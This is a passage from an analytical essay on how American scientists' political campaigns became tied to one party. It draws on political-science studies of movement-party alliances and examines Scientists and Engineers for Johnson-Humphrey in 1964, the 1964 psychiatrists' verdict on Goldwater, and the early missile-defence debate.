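# When Scientists' Advocacy Becomes Identified with One Party: From the 1964 Election to AI Safety

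## How an alliance with one party can help or harm a movement

American scientists have campaigned since the early nuclear age on issues such as bomb tests, missile defences, climate change and, more recently, the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Some of these campaigns became identified with one of the two major parties, usually the Democrats. In some cases the scientists chose this. In others their opponents labelled them partisan, or the parties split over an issue that had not divided them before.

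It is hard to tell whether being identified with a party helps a movement. A party can pass laws, appoint officials and fund research, which a movement cannot do from outside government. But American parties lose power regularly, and a movement that gained influence through one may lose it when that party does. The same alliance can explain why a movement won something and why it lost it ten years later. Political scientists have studied such alliances mostly in labour, civil rights, religious and antiwar movements, so their findings apply to scientists only by analogy, and the analogy fits better in some respects than in others.

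### Political, partisan, and called partisan

A physicist who testifies to Congress against a weapon is acting politically, because she wants to influence a government decision. She is acting as a partisan when she works for a party's candidates, as the members of Scientists and Engineers for Johnson-Humphrey did in 1964. Even if she never works on a campaign, a Republican senator may still call her a mouthpiece for the Democrats.

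Partisan entanglement occurs when many people see a movement as belonging to one party, whether or not its members sought this. A label, an endorsement or a change in the parties themselves can cause it. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, studied the long fight over Prohibition, the constitutional ban on alcohol, and found that party does not seem to have played any role when Congress first dealt with it. By 1932 the Democratic platform called for repeal. Partisan sorting is the process by which positions on an issue come to line up with party membership, among politicians, voters or both. It can entangle a movement even when the movement's members have not changed their views.

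### Four measures of durability

Durability means how long a movement's gains last, and the gains are of such different kinds that a single measure would mislead.

- Organisations last if they keep their members, staff and money. The coalition that filled the National Mall in Washington with antiwar protesters in early 2007 could not do so two years later.
- Access to government lasts if officials go on listening after an election, as when a new president keeps the scientific advisers of the old one.
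- Policies last if they stay in force. Prohibition entered the Constitution in 1919 and left it in 1933.
- Credibility across parties lasts if voters on both sides go on believing what the movement tells them. Suppose a medical society endorses a presidential candidate, and the other candidate's supporters then stop trusting its advice on vaccines. It has paid a credibility cost, even if its budget is in perfect order.

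A movement can have access to a party and still not get the policy it wants. Labour unions allied themselves with the Democrats in the 1930s and won the Wagner Act of 1935, which protected union organising. In 1947 a Republican Congress responded with the Taft–Hartley Act, which includes a clause letting states pass the "right-to-work" laws that unions detest. Most House Democrats voted for it too. Democratic platforms then called for repeal of the act, in whole or in part, nine times between 1948 and 1980, by Mayhew and Yan's count. Despite more than thirty years of access to the party, the unions could not get the clause repealed, and it is still law. Conversely, a group could see its donations soar because a hostile president has shut it out.

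### How an alliance can hurt

A group is captured when its party takes its support for granted because the group has no other party to turn to. Frymer's *Uneasy Alliances* (2010, first published in 1999) used this idea to explain the position of black voters. Swing voters, most of them white, decide elections, and both parties court them partly by keeping their distance from black voters. The Democrats risk little by doing this because they don't expect black voters to defect, and the Republicans have given up on winning them. Frymer was disputing a standard view that competition between two parties forces at least one of them to reach out to neglected groups.

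Frymer's argument applies only partly to scientists. They are a tiny share of the electorate, so a party that neglects them loses few votes, and if the other party is hostile, they can't credibly threaten to leave. But in Frymer's account, parties also gain something by visibly avoiding the captive group, and it is much less obvious that a candidate gains anything by avoiding scientists.

A movement can also lose its members when its ally wins. Heaney and Rojas (2015), in *Party in the Street*, concluded that this happened to the American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. For an earlier article, *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), they had collected 5,398 surveys from people at antiwar demonstrations. They did this at 27 protests between January 2007 and December 2009, mostly in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco, according to a news account, *Did Obama's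 election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011). The surveys covered demonstrators' party, organisations, past activism and reasons for coming. The researchers also interviewed movement leaders and observed lobby days, vigils and planning meetings.

On 27 January 2007, weeks after the Democrats took control of Congress, an estimated 100,000 people rallied on the National Mall, according to Reason's *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement*. By 2009 the largest antiwar rallies drew only hundreds, according to a passage from Heaney and Rojas's book quoted in ZNetwork's *It's the Blind Partisanship*. The demonstrators still had reason to protest, because the wars had not ended and, as the economist Bryan Caplan (2015) noted when writing about the book, Barack Obama's policies on war and national security resembled those of George W. Bush. Heaney and Rojas argue that many Democrats in the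 crowds had been protesting against a Republican president and stopped once their own party had won. Their departure broke up the broad coalitions and left smaller, more radical ones.

A survey of demonstrators cannot reach people who have stopped demonstrating, so their motives for leaving have to be inferred from who was still there. There were also other changes between 2007 and 2009, including a financial crisis and a steep fall in American casualties in Iraq. Still, the timing is explained by an electoral victory rather than one on policy. The evidence also partly favours alliance, because hostility to Bush had helped draw people to the Mall in the first place. Heaney and Rojas themselves called the years from 2003 to 2006 a "useful alliance" between the movement and the Democrats, in a line quoted in Reason's *Peace Nixed*.

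An alliance with one party can also put off the other party's voters. Voters use signals from party leaders, called party cues, to infer what people like them should think about an issue. When prominent Democrats take up a scientists' cause, Republicans who had never thought about it may learn only that it is a Democratic cause. Research on climate change has examined this at length. Politicians also notice these signals. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, told a Niskanen Center podcast that even a policy that once had Republican support can become politically difficult for Republicans once it is identified with Democrats.

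Losing the other party's support harms a movement because Congress passes very little on one party's votes. Curry and Lee found in *Nonparty Government* that most laws, including landmark ones, still attract substantial support from both parties. According to a University of Maryland news release on the research, majority parties had 254 policy priorities over some thirty years and achieved only 10 of them, or 4%, as clear successes without support from members and top leaders of the minority.

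A party that returns to power can retaliate against institutions it associates with its opponents by closing an office, cutting a grant programme or dismissing a panel of advisers. David Lewis (2002) disputed the common belief that government agencies last forever, and argued that scholars had overlooked the many that ended because party control of Congress and the White House had changed. Often the work moves elsewhere. When Congress eliminated the Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, it created a new board for the remaining functions. But a new majority may close an agency because it costs too much or because it disagrees with the agency's purpose, so showing that a government punished a scientific body for its politics requires evidence of motive, such as a diary or a memo.

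### What a movement can get in return

The case for alliance starts from the electoral system. The Nation's *How to Take Over a Political Party* argues that the Electoral College and first-past-the-post elections entrench two parties and that movements that found their own parties tend to do badly, so most conflict takes place inside the existing ones. A movement offers a party votes, or the money and networks that bring votes, and the party advances the movement's agenda in exchange.

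Daniel Schlozman's *When Movements Anchor Parties* (2015) compares five movements to examine what happens when a movement's alliance with a party becomes permanent. Organised labour secured a lasting place in the Democratic Party from the 1930s, as the Christian Right did in the Republican Party from the 1970s, and each shaped its party's priorities for decades. The abolitionists after the Civil War, the Populists of the 1890s and the movement against the Vietnam War never secured such a place. Schlozman argues that a party accepts an alliance only when it expects to gain by it, and that the movement has to accept compromises and partial victories, though he thinks the alliance is still worthwhile for the movement.

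Frymer counted the Christian Right among the groups that had recently become captive, while Schlozman treats it as a model of successful anchoring. The difference depends partly on when one judges the alliance. In the 1990s, religious conservatives had voted Republican for years, and abortion was still a constitutional right. In 2022 the Supreme Court ended that right, with three justices appointed by a Republican president in the majority. Recent alliances are therefore hard to judge, because a movement that looks captured after twenty years may turn out to have been patient.

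A smaller comparison suggests the same conclusion as Schlozman's. Heaney and Rojas compare the antiwar movement with the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of Obama's first term, and Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest against economic inequality. Good Authority's *What happened to the antiwar movement*, a review of their book, observes that the Tea Party was closest to a party and had the most success, although it was never as large as the antiwar movement at its height. Three movements are weak evidence, though, and the Tea Party wanted lower taxes and less government from a party that already favoured both.

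Commons Library's *Should we disrupt the Democratic Party or try to take it over?* sets out the view of Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, two theorists of protest, that movements get their power by creating conflicts that politicise voters and leave politicians scrambling to respond. A movement that works inside a party without causing conflict would, on this account, give up its main source of power.

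Scientists don't fit either model well. They have few votes to deliver and rarely disrupt anything. Their donors may have money, but scientists themselves mostly bring authority, the public's willingness to believe them on technical matters. A union's votes are worth as much to a party after ten elections as after one, but scientists' authority may decline with each endorsement if more voters come to see them as just another group of partisans.

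### Whether laws outlast the coalitions that passed them

Political scientists have large samples for only one measure of durability, the survival of policies. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) followed the federal domestic programmes that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. Patashnik summarised their results on the Niskanen Center podcast: a programme in its first ten years has a 4 to 5% chance each year of changing form or ending, and a 1% chance of being terminated outright; about 15% are gone within twenty years. Programmes that survive the first decade are much more likely to continue unchanged. Berry and his colleagues also found that a programme is most at risk when the party balance in Congress differs sharply from what it was when the programme was created.

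Outright repeal of a major law is rarer. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, catalogued 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, an average of 1.3 per Congress. Using survival analysis, which estimates how long something lasts, they found that repeal is most likely when the majority party is ideologically united and has just returned to power after a long period in the minority. Each condition strengthens the effect of the other. Their model implied that when Republicans took both chambers in 1995 after decades as the "permanent minority", a one-standard-deviation rise in their unity would roughly triple the probability of repeal (an increase of 208%). They found that greater unity made no difference for a majority that had held both chambers throughout the previous decade.

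Their later book, *Congress in Reverse*, bears more directly on alliances. Patashnik reports its finding that a law's risk of repeal rises for about a decade after the president signs it. The book also found that the risk depends on which party the votes came from, not only on how many there were. A law supported by every member of the majority party and nobody else is more likely to be repealed than one supported by half of each party.

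This is the best quantitative evidence against relying on one party, but it needs two qualifications. First, in a study of sixty years of bills described in Econlib's *Undoing Past Policies*, repeals were the least likely of five types of legislation to pass either chamber. The Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Democrats passed alone in 2010, survived more than fifty symbolic votes and then a Republican Congress and president in 2017, according to the publisher's summary of *Congress in Reverse*. It still lost its individual mandate and several cost controls, and Mayhew and Yan conclude from such cases that an enactment "can be just a first draft". Second, a movement whose real choice is between a party-line law and no law might reasonably accept the law, even if it could later be changed, and Patashnik does not advise against it.

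Some studies, however, point the opposite way. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, argued that divided government at the time of enactment affects whether Congress later alters a law, and a related project report, listed in the database Grantome, found that laws last longer when they pass under unified government. These results can be consistent with the findings on repeal. One party may control the whole government and still pass a law with votes from the other, and Maltzman and Shipan counted amendments, which are far more common than repeals. A bargain between hostile parties may produce a law that both would rather amend than repeal. The project report also found that less divisive laws last longer, which gives some support to building cross-party coalitions (alliances on one issue that include elected members of both major parties).

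These figures cover only statutes and the programmes they create. Scientists' campaigns have often won other things, such as treaties, advisory posts and executive decisions, many of which a president can undo without Congress's approval.

### The problem of inference

Perhaps half a dozen scientists' movements in the past sixty years have had a clear tie to one party, and they can't be treated as repeated tests under the same conditions because the parties changed over that time. Sidney Tarrow, who studies social movements, describes a party system that began to hollow out in the second half of the twentieth century, while movements, interest groups and parties increasingly used the same methods. A scientist who endorsed a Democrat in 1964 was supporting a party with a large conservative wing in the South. Sixty years later, the same endorsement meant taking a side between parties that were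 much more completely divided.

Reverse causation is a worse difficulty. Suppose one party turns against a body of research because its conclusions threaten an industry or a weapons programme. The scientists, no longer welcome there, begin to work with the other party. A few years later the hostile party wins an election and cuts their funding. The hostility came before both the alliance and the cuts, and might have led to the same cuts without the alliance, but anyone who starts the history at the alliance will conclude that it provoked the cuts.

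Success stories have a similar bias in the opposite direction. If parties accept only movements that already have something to offer, as Schlozman argues, then the movements inside parties were already stronger, and their later victories make the alliance look more helpful than it was. Similarly, laws that draw votes from both parties may last because they were uncontroversial, regardless of who lobbied for them.

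The order of events can help show whether an endorsement harmed a group of scientists. If politicians attacked the group before any of its members endorsed a candidate, the endorsement cannot have caused those attacks, though it may have made later ones easier. It also helps to compare the group with a scientific body in a related field that faced the same president but stayed out of the campaign. If both lost their funding, the endorsement was probably not the reason.

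## Scientists and Engineers for Johnson-Humphrey, 1964 to 1966

### Scientists in politics before 1964

In the autumn of 1945 many of the physicists and chemists who had built the atomic bomb began lobbying Congress against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large say in atomic research. Its sponsors, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, were Democrats. So was Senator Brien McMahon, whose rival bill for a civilian Atomic Energy Commission the scientists supported. A scientist could therefore take either side without choosing between the parties. McMahon's bill became law, with amendments, in August 1946. The scientists' local groups formed the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which continued to present its views to both Democrats and Republicans.

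The debate over nuclear testing brought some scientists closer to the Democratic Party. In 1956 Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, proposed that the United States stop testing hydrogen bombs, and scientists at Caltech and several other universities issued statements supporting him. President Eisenhower rejected the idea and won re-election easily. Two years later he suspended American tests, which gave the scientists who had backed Stevenson part of what they wanted.

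Between those two decisions, Eisenhower acquired new advisers. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, he made James Killian, the president of MIT, his science adviser and brought a committee of outside experts into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Wang (2015), in *Sputnik Moments*, describes Killian as a leader of the moderate wing of American science. Eisenhower passed over people like Edward Teller, a physicist who wanted to vastly expand the nuclear arsenal in response to Sputnik. The committee's members were also moderates, and at least half were said to be Democrats. One of them, the MIT engineer Jerome Wiesner, advised John Kennedy's presidential campaign in 1960 while still sitting on Eisenhower's committee.

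The parties had begun to organise scientists by then. *Physicists and the elections*, a November 1966 report in Physics Today, mentions an advisory committee on science and technology that the Democrats set up in 1959 while out of the White House. The Republicans followed with a science and engineering group, which later joined forces with the party's arts and sciences division. Both were party bodies that consulted scientists, whereas in 1964 scientists formed an organisation to ask the public for votes.

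### A bipartisan committee for a Democratic president

The group announced its formation on 13 August 1964 as "Scientists and Engineers for Johnson", and added Hubert Humphrey's name after the Democrats chose him for vice-president later that month. FAS's *Nuclear Weapons in Campaign* (1964), the September issue of the federation's newsletter, described it as a bipartisan committee. Its national organisers included Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, and George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb and succeeded Killian as Eisenhower's science adviser. More than forty professors, scientists and company executives joined them. Seven founding members taught at Harvard, according to The Harvard Crimson, and three of the seven had Nobel Prizes.

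Donald MacArthur ran the organisation from Washington as executive director. His wife, Diana, was a niece of Lady Bird Johnson, the president's wife, and the couple both worked for the campaign, according to the LBJ Library's *Personal Papers of Diana T. MacArthur* (2017). The New Atlantis (2004), a journal on technology and society, wrote that a member of Johnson's family launched the organisation, which could mean either of them. The family connection makes it harder to see the group as a spontaneous movement of worried scientists, but it doesn't explain why former White House advisers and Nobel laureates were willing to join.

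The claim to be bipartisan had some basis. Kistiakowsky had served a Republican president, and the information scientist Eugene Garfield wrote that the Pennsylvania committee had Republican, Democratic and independent members and took no partisan position on local candidates. Many other Republicans deserted their nominee, Barry Goldwater, that year, and Gallup estimated that about one Republican voter in five chose Johnson. But the group existed to elect the Democratic ticket, which was a partisan purpose whatever its members' affiliations. Some members could accurately have been called Republicans who opposed Goldwater, but "bipartisan" suggested that the organisation was not taking sides in the election.

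FAS, by contrast, endorsed neither candidate in the same election, though its preferences were easy to guess. On 17 August its representative, the physicist John Toll, gave the Democrats' platform committee six policy positions. The federation had already presented three of them at the Republican convention. It presented the other three, on arms control, the United Nations and space, only to the Democrats, and called them a natural continuation of that party's established policies.

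### Radio, money and the White House

According to The New Atlantis, the group raised half a million dollars (roughly $5 million today) and registered 50,000 members. The membership figure came from the group itself, and joining may have meant little more than signing a form. Still, the group's surviving papers include lists of state coordinators, fund-raising letters and expenditure reports, which suggest it was a working campaign organisation and not only a list of famous names. It opened a Washington office, paid for thousands of radio advertisements and published a booklet called *The Alternative is Frightening*. In the same year the Council for a Livable World, a scientists' committee that raised money for Senate candidates, contributed $124,000 to help elect nine senators.

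On one radio programme, an elite panel of scientists with Washington connections discussed Goldwater's views on nuclear arms. Kistiakowsky called the senator "clearly unqualified to be trusted with the great powers of the Presidency" (quoted in a review in American Scientist, 2002).

The live meetings could be much quieter. On 14 October Kistiakowsky, Wiesner and Charles Townes, provost of MIT and an inventor of the maser, spoke at Harvard with two political scientists on "The Presidency in the Atomic Age". The Harvard Crimson wrote that it might be the lowest-keyed political rally of the campaign. All the speakers argued that Goldwater was unfit for the office, and most of the audience already agreed. Stanley Hoffmann, one of the political scientists, was the sharpest, saying that even the Germans flinched at Goldwater's "mixture of the big stick, the large mouth and the small brain".

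The White House meeting on 6 October had a different purpose. MacArthur (1964) invited Arthur Kornberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biochemist, by telegram to join a small group that would tell the president how essential it was to continue the "enlightened policies" of his and the previous administration, and discuss how to strengthen the national programme in science, technology and health. According to a second telegram, Kornberg was to come to the Executive Office Building at ten o'clock, before the group met Johnson.

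The 38 scientists, engineers and physicians who came to pledge their support for Johnson's election included ten Nobel laureates, two university presidents and several industrial executives, according to the note published with his *Remarks at a Meeting of "Scientists and Engineers for Johnson-Humphrey"* (1964). In his prepared text, Johnson boasted that the government supported research and education "on a scale without parallel in history" and promised to keep American science second to none. He did not mention Goldwater. "Science transcends partisanship," he told the delegation, and he noted that many of its members had served presidents of both parties.

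### Two different reasons to vote for Johnson

The group argued that Goldwater could not be trusted with nuclear weapons and that Johnson would look after research. These arguments suited different audiences.

At a news conference in October 1963, Goldwater proposed cutting American ground forces in Europe by at least a third and, to compensate, letting NATO commanders use tactical nuclear weapons in an emergency such as a massive surprise attack. He later limited this authority to NATO's supreme commander. He also called small nuclear weapons "conventional". At the Republican convention in the summer of 1964, Governor William Scranton of Pennsylvania and other opponents of Goldwater tried and failed to get a platform pledge that only the president would control nuclear weapons. The scientists' statement of principles also endorsed exclusive presidential control, which put the group close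 to Goldwater's Republican opponents on this question. The statement also committed the group to ending the arms race through disarmament "with adequate safeguards".

The facts about nuclear control were less clear than the campaign made them sound. FAS reported that by September Goldwater was saying he did not want to give field commanders any new authority. His aides cited magazine articles claiming that NATO's commander could already use atomic weapons in certain emergencies, such as an attack that destroyed communications. The Pentagon declined to comment. Records declassified in the 1990s showed that Eisenhower had given some commanders advance authority for such emergencies and that Johnson had kept the arrangement. Goldwater's account of existing practice was nearer the truth than most voters could have known. This weakened the contrast between a reckless challenger and a president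 who kept every nuclear decision to himself, though it did not make Goldwater a safe choice.

Most of the case against Goldwater did not depend on science. A chemist could tell voters what a small nuclear weapon would do to a German town, but had no special expertise in judging whether Goldwater had the temperament to avoid using one. At Harvard, Wiesner said that Goldwater thought nuclear war inevitable in this century, and that as president he "might just decide to get it over" if the strain of avoiding it became unbearable. Wiesner was guessing about Goldwater's state of mind. The former science advisers had some claim to be heard on this because they had seen two presidents handle nuclear questions up close, but that was experience of government, not expertise in chemistry or engineering.

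The research argument appears most plainly in a letter to *Chemical and Engineering News*, the American Chemical Society's magazine. When the magazine reported the group's formation in August, some readers criticised it for covering a political event. Garfield (1964), in *Committee of scientists and engineers for Johnson and Humphrey*, replied that it was news when a large group of scientists took up its social responsibility. He then gave fellow chemists professional reasons to vote for Johnson. Humphrey had long been interested in scientific information, the field in which Garfield had built his business. Garfield wrote that most scientists hoped federal research money would move from development to basic and medical research, and that the Johnson-Humphrey position on this was clear, while Goldwater offered only "a generalized opposition to federal spending of any kind".

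Garfield answered the objection that scientists were voting for their own budgets by pointing out that many of the group's supporters worked on weapons. If they had been "acting in pure self-interest", he argued, they would have backed the candidate who promised to spend more on weapons. This was a fair answer for the weapons engineers, but not for the academic researchers, who stood to gain from the shift in spending he was recommending.

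These two arguments gave the members different relationships with Johnson. Members who joined because they feared Goldwater got what they wanted on election night and owed Johnson nothing afterwards. Those who wanted research money still had an interest in a friendly administration, but would judge it by each year's budget.

### The scientists for Goldwater

A committee of scientists for Goldwater had been forming for about a month when Garfield, in his letter printed in late October, doubted that one existed. In late September, FAS reported, the Republican National Committee was about to turn a group of Goldwater's advisers into a Task Force on Science, Space and the Atom. Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, headed it. The other members named were Teller; Willard Libby, who had won a Nobel Prize for radiocarbon dating; Shields Warren, a pathologist; and General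 Arthur Trudeau, who had directed the Army's research. A separate organisation, Citizens for Goldwater, had enlisted ten members of a planned committee of 40 to 50 prominent scientists and engineers. In mid-October the magazine now called Science News ran an article titled *Scientists for Goldwater* (1964).

Strauss and Teller had pressed for the hydrogen bomb, and Teller had testified against the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which Goldwater also opposed. The two campaigns therefore divided scientists largely over an existing disagreement, and Goldwater's nomination turned that dispute among experts into a choice between candidates. Eisenhower, though a Republican, had been on the opposite side from Goldwater. Wang writes that Kistiakowsky and Wiesner both credited Eisenhower with teaching them the limits of military technology, and when Kistiakowsky campaigned against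 Goldwater in 1964, he was defending views he had formed in a Republican White House. This is some evidence that the scientists had moved less than the party had.

The Republican task force somewhat resembled the counter-expert groups of later decades, in which credentialed people organised to dispute an existing scientists' movement. But it grew out of a candidate's circle of advisers and, like its larger rival, was campaigning in an election.

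Johnson won 61% of the vote and 44 states. *Scientists at the Federal Trough* (Rankin, 2002) says that the scientists' mobilisation contributed to Goldwater's defeat, but offers no evidence of how much. It can't have decided the election. Johnson won by nearly 16 million votes, so even if each of the 50,000 members had persuaded a hundred Goldwater supporters to switch, he would still have won the popular vote without those switches. Democratic campaigners were also calling Goldwater "trigger-happy" independently of the scientists. The scientists may have made the charge more respectable, but nobody has separated their effect from the party's.

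### The psychiatrists' verdict

Psychiatrists also became involved in the campaign, but with less control over what happened. *Fact*, a magazine published by Ralph Ginzburg, sent a questionnaire to the 12,356 psychiatrists on an American Medical Association list, asking whether Goldwater was psychologically fit to be president. Of the about 2,400 who replied, 1,189 said he was not, 657 said he was, and the rest said they did not know enough to judge or gave no opinion. The magazine's cover announced that 1,189 psychiatrists considered him unfit.

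That was just under half of those who answered and fewer than one in ten of those *Fact* had asked. The psychiatrists who replied probably held stronger views than those who didn't, so the result is weak evidence of what the profession thought. Some respondents diagnosed Goldwater without having met him. He sued for libel, and in 1968 a jury awarded him $1 in compensatory damages and $75,000 in punitive damages. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what became known as the Goldwater rule, which makes it unethical for psychiatrists to give a professional opinion on a public figure without examining the person and obtaining consent.

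No comparable rule followed for physicists or chemists, although Wiesner's remark about the strain of office came close to an amateur diagnosis. The difference lies in what each profession claimed to know. When a psychiatrist calls a candidate paranoid, readers will assume that he reached this clinical term by a clinical method. They can see that a physicist who calls the same candidate unqualified is giving a political opinion, even if his title makes it sound weightier. The psychiatrists also had a professional association that could amend its ethics code, while Scientists and Engineers for Johnson-Humphrey had no authority over anyone's right to practise.

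The scientists chose their own spokesmen and wrote their own statement, whereas *Fact* had organised the psychiatrists from outside their profession, used their replies for its own purposes and left their professional body to repair the damage. Any damage to the scientists' credibility is much harder to find. The complaints to *Chemical and Engineering News* show that some chemists disliked seeing politics in their trade magazine, but no survey from the time measured whether Goldwater's voters came to trust scientists less.

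### Two years later

By November 1966 many of the physicists who had campaigned for Johnson had withdrawn their support, and several were among his sharpest critics. Physics Today learned this from politically active scientists around the country. It took no poll, so we don't know what percentage had withdrawn, and people with strong opinions were probably easier to find. The main reason they gave was the Vietnam War, especially its escalation and the use of chemicals against crops. One department head, astonished to be asked whether he was still enthusiastic, said, "I didn't want to see the trees defoliated in Vietnam so I supported Johnson." Goldwater had talked in May 1964 about clearing jungle cover with small atomic weapons, and Johnson's forces were now clearing it with herbicides.

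The group was announced six days after Congress authorised Johnson to use force in Southeast Asia, yet the principles that FAS reported did not mention Vietnam, so the scientists had no promise about the war to hold him to. They had asked for disarmament, presidential control of nuclear weapons, exploration of the oceans and more attention to the human benefits of space research. Quite a few told Physics Today that they had never been Johnson partisans and had joined the Democrats only to stop Goldwater. By that account, the alliance had achieved its purpose, and their later opposition did not mean that either side had betrayed the other.

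The supporters who had hoped for research money also had grievances. Johnson's recent emphasis on practical research alarmed scientists who did basic work, and critics complained that he wanted scientists to approve science policy rather than help create it. Physics Today referred in the same issue to a "depressed climate for science funding" in Washington. In 1968 Wilbur Mills, the leading tax-writer in Congress, refused to raise income tax without spending cuts, and having an ally in the White House did not protect scientists from the squeeze on the whole budget. Smith (1969), in *Nixon on science*, thought the resulting budgets were gravely damaging academic science.

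It may not have protected individual critics either. *Science, Politics, and U.S. Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Johnson "is said to have" personally struck out some academic research projects because the researchers opposed the war. That is thin evidence for a serious charge, but his irritation with the universities was public. In a speech at the Brookings Institution, he attacked academic critics for bringing to foreign policy a standard they would never accept in the laboratory. The historian Eric Goldman, his liaison with the academic world, had already quit.

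Physics Today reported that the Democrats had "long taken the support of the scientific community for granted", which resembles capture, but also that Republicans were trying to offer scientists an alternative. The Republican Party's arts and sciences division, started around 1960, had grown quickly after Goldwater's defeat to several thousand professors and researchers, about a third of them physical scientists. They wrote speeches, prepared position papers and appeared on radio and television for Republican candidates. In California, Libby was campaigning for Ronald Reagan, who was running for governor.

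But the division's director admitted that it had little chance of attracting the scientists who were leaving the Democrats. He hoped to find Republicans who were already on campus and had kept quiet. Officials of both parties agreed that a Congress elected only by physicists would be only somewhat more Democratic than the one the public chose, so there was a Republican minority to recruit. The Republican Party was still no alternative for the disillusioned scientists who had supported Johnson in 1964, because many Republicans also supported the war.

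Instead, many organized around particular issues, signing appeals that asked Johnson to ban chemical weapons in Vietnam or to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. Others fought the Democratic leadership from inside the party. In New Jersey, a reform group under the physicist George Yevick ran four candidates in the 1966 primaries, two of them physicists and one a biologist. Winston Bostick, who headed the physics department at Stevens Institute of Technology, did best, with 41% of the vote. He had written to hundreds of physicists around the country for money, and 51 sent a total of $604.

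Cameron Satterthwaite, a physicist at the University of Illinois, ran for the House as a regular Democrat and did better with the same method. He wrote to some 4,000 people from the directories of the American Physical Society and FAS, and about a tenth of them sent him a total of roughly $3,000. He had been active in FAS, and many colleagues expected him to attack the administration over Vietnam. He told Physics Today that this would be "politically unrealistic" in a district of farm and labour voters. He was probably right, but a scientist who had to keep quiet about the war to be a viable candidate was of limited use to colleagues who cared most about stopping it. He lost in November, as did Weston Vivian, a Michigan engineer with a doctorate who had won his House seat by 1,500 votes in the Johnson landslide.

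The war also divided scientists who had stayed out of the 1964 campaign. According to FAS (1966), when the FAS Council first discussed Vietnam in April 1965, about half its members wanted to make a statement and the others thought the subject was not appropriate for the federation, though they eventually agreed on a statement. So Johnson's scientists might well have fallen out over the war even if they had never endorsed him, though the endorsement added embarrassment.

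### An organisation for one election

The group's surviving papers run from August to November 1964. It was named for two candidates in one election, and Daniel Greenberg, a journalist who covered the campaign for *Science*, later called it an "ad hoc organization" and a "one-time" venture. The group lasted about three months, but nothing in its statement of principles or its activities suggests that its founders meant it to continue. Its disappearance is therefore poor evidence that alliances with a party destroy scientists' movements.

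Greenberg gave two reasons why scientists did not repeat the exercise, in a passage from his book *Science, Money, and Politics* (2001) that The New Atlantis quotes. No later candidate frightened them as much as Goldwater had, and some scientists, including people Goldwater had alarmed, doubted whether an enterprise "dedicated to truth-seeking" belonged in party politics. He also believed that the campaign contributed to President Nixon's later decision to abolish the science advisory committee, but that is a claim about Nixon's motives and needs evidence from Nixon's side. An essay on the book in London Review of Books goes further, saying that the leaders of American science "learned the costs of acquiring a political appearance".

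In an excerpt from the same book published by the American Physical Society, Greenberg argued that scientists should be more involved in politics. He thought they had made themselves marginal in public affairs by keeping out of elections. They had plenty of federal money and very little public scrutiny, which in his view suited them better than it suited the country. Doctors, lawyers and schoolteachers ran political action committees, and he asked why scientists did not. On this view, the problem with the 1964 effort was that nobody followed it up. A lasting organisation could have asked Johnson for something in return for its support and pressured him when he refused. Without one, the scientists had no such leverage after the election and could only sign petitions like everyone else.

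In 1968, however, scientists and engineers organised again, this time for three candidates. This counts against both the claim that 1964 happened only once and the claim that misgivings drove scientists out of elections. Smith, writing a few weeks after Nixon's inauguration, treated the Johnson group as a precedent. The largest of the 1968 groups, with the most Nobel laureates, supported Senator Eugene McCarthy, who had challenged Johnson for the Democratic nomination over Vietnam. Humphrey's group was smaller and more vocal, and drew on his record as chairman of the government's space and marine science councils. The group for Nixon, who won, trailed far behind both.

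## The missile-defence debate and the end of Nixon's science advisers, 1966 to 1976

In 1968, while some scientists were organising for McCarthy, Humphrey or Nixon, others were organising against the anti-ballistic missile (ABM), an interceptor designed to destroy incoming missiles. A Democratic president decided to deploy it, a Republican president took over the plan, and the scientists who objected found allies in both parties. Some of these scientists, including Kistiakowsky and Wiesner, had asked the public to vote against Goldwater in 1964 and were now asking senators to vote against a programme, which makes the ABM debate a useful comparison with the earlier campaign.

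### Sentinel, Safeguard and the objections to them

In 1966 Congress voted money for missile defence that Robert McNamara, Johnson's defence secretary, had not requested. McNamara doubted that any system could stop a Soviet attack, but in September 1967 he announced Sentinel, a "thin" defence of American cities against the few missiles he expected China to have by the 1970s. Nixon replaced it in March 1969 with Safeguard, which used the same equipment but, according to Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style*, would chiefly protect missile silos, bomber bases and the military command centre in Washington.

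In both systems, radars would track the incoming warheads and guide two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor. Spartan would explode above the atmosphere, hundreds of miles away. In the last seconds before impact, Sprint would try to destroy any warheads Spartan had missed.

Hans Bethe, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Cornell, and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, published the best-known case against such systems in *Scientific American* in March 1968. They argued that an attacker could defeat the defence cheaply. Above the atmosphere, there is no air to slow a light balloon more than a heavy warhead, so the two travel together and can look much alike on radar. The defenders must either fire at every balloon or wait until the air strips the balloons away, when only Sprint can still intercept the warheads. The attacker can also send more warheads than there are interceptors. High-altitude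 nuclear explosions, including the defenders' own, could blind the radars for a time, and one warhead landing nearby could wreck a radar on which many interceptors depended.

The radars' vulnerability was a bigger problem for Safeguard than for Sentinel. A concrete silo can survive a blast that would destroy a radar, so an attacker targeting the silos could first attack the radars protecting them.

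Other eminent scientists, including Teller, supported deployment and replied that even an imperfect defence would leave the Soviet Union unsure how many American missiles it could destroy. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed the opponents' calculations of how many missiles would survive an attack without Safeguard. In 1971 a committee of the Operations Research Society of America largely took his side and criticised the analysis of several opponents, including Wiesner. The committee's members disagreed about whether a professional society should judge such a dispute, but the report shows that a scientist who opposed a weapon could lose some credibility among colleagues even when no party was involved.

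### From the suburbs to the Senate

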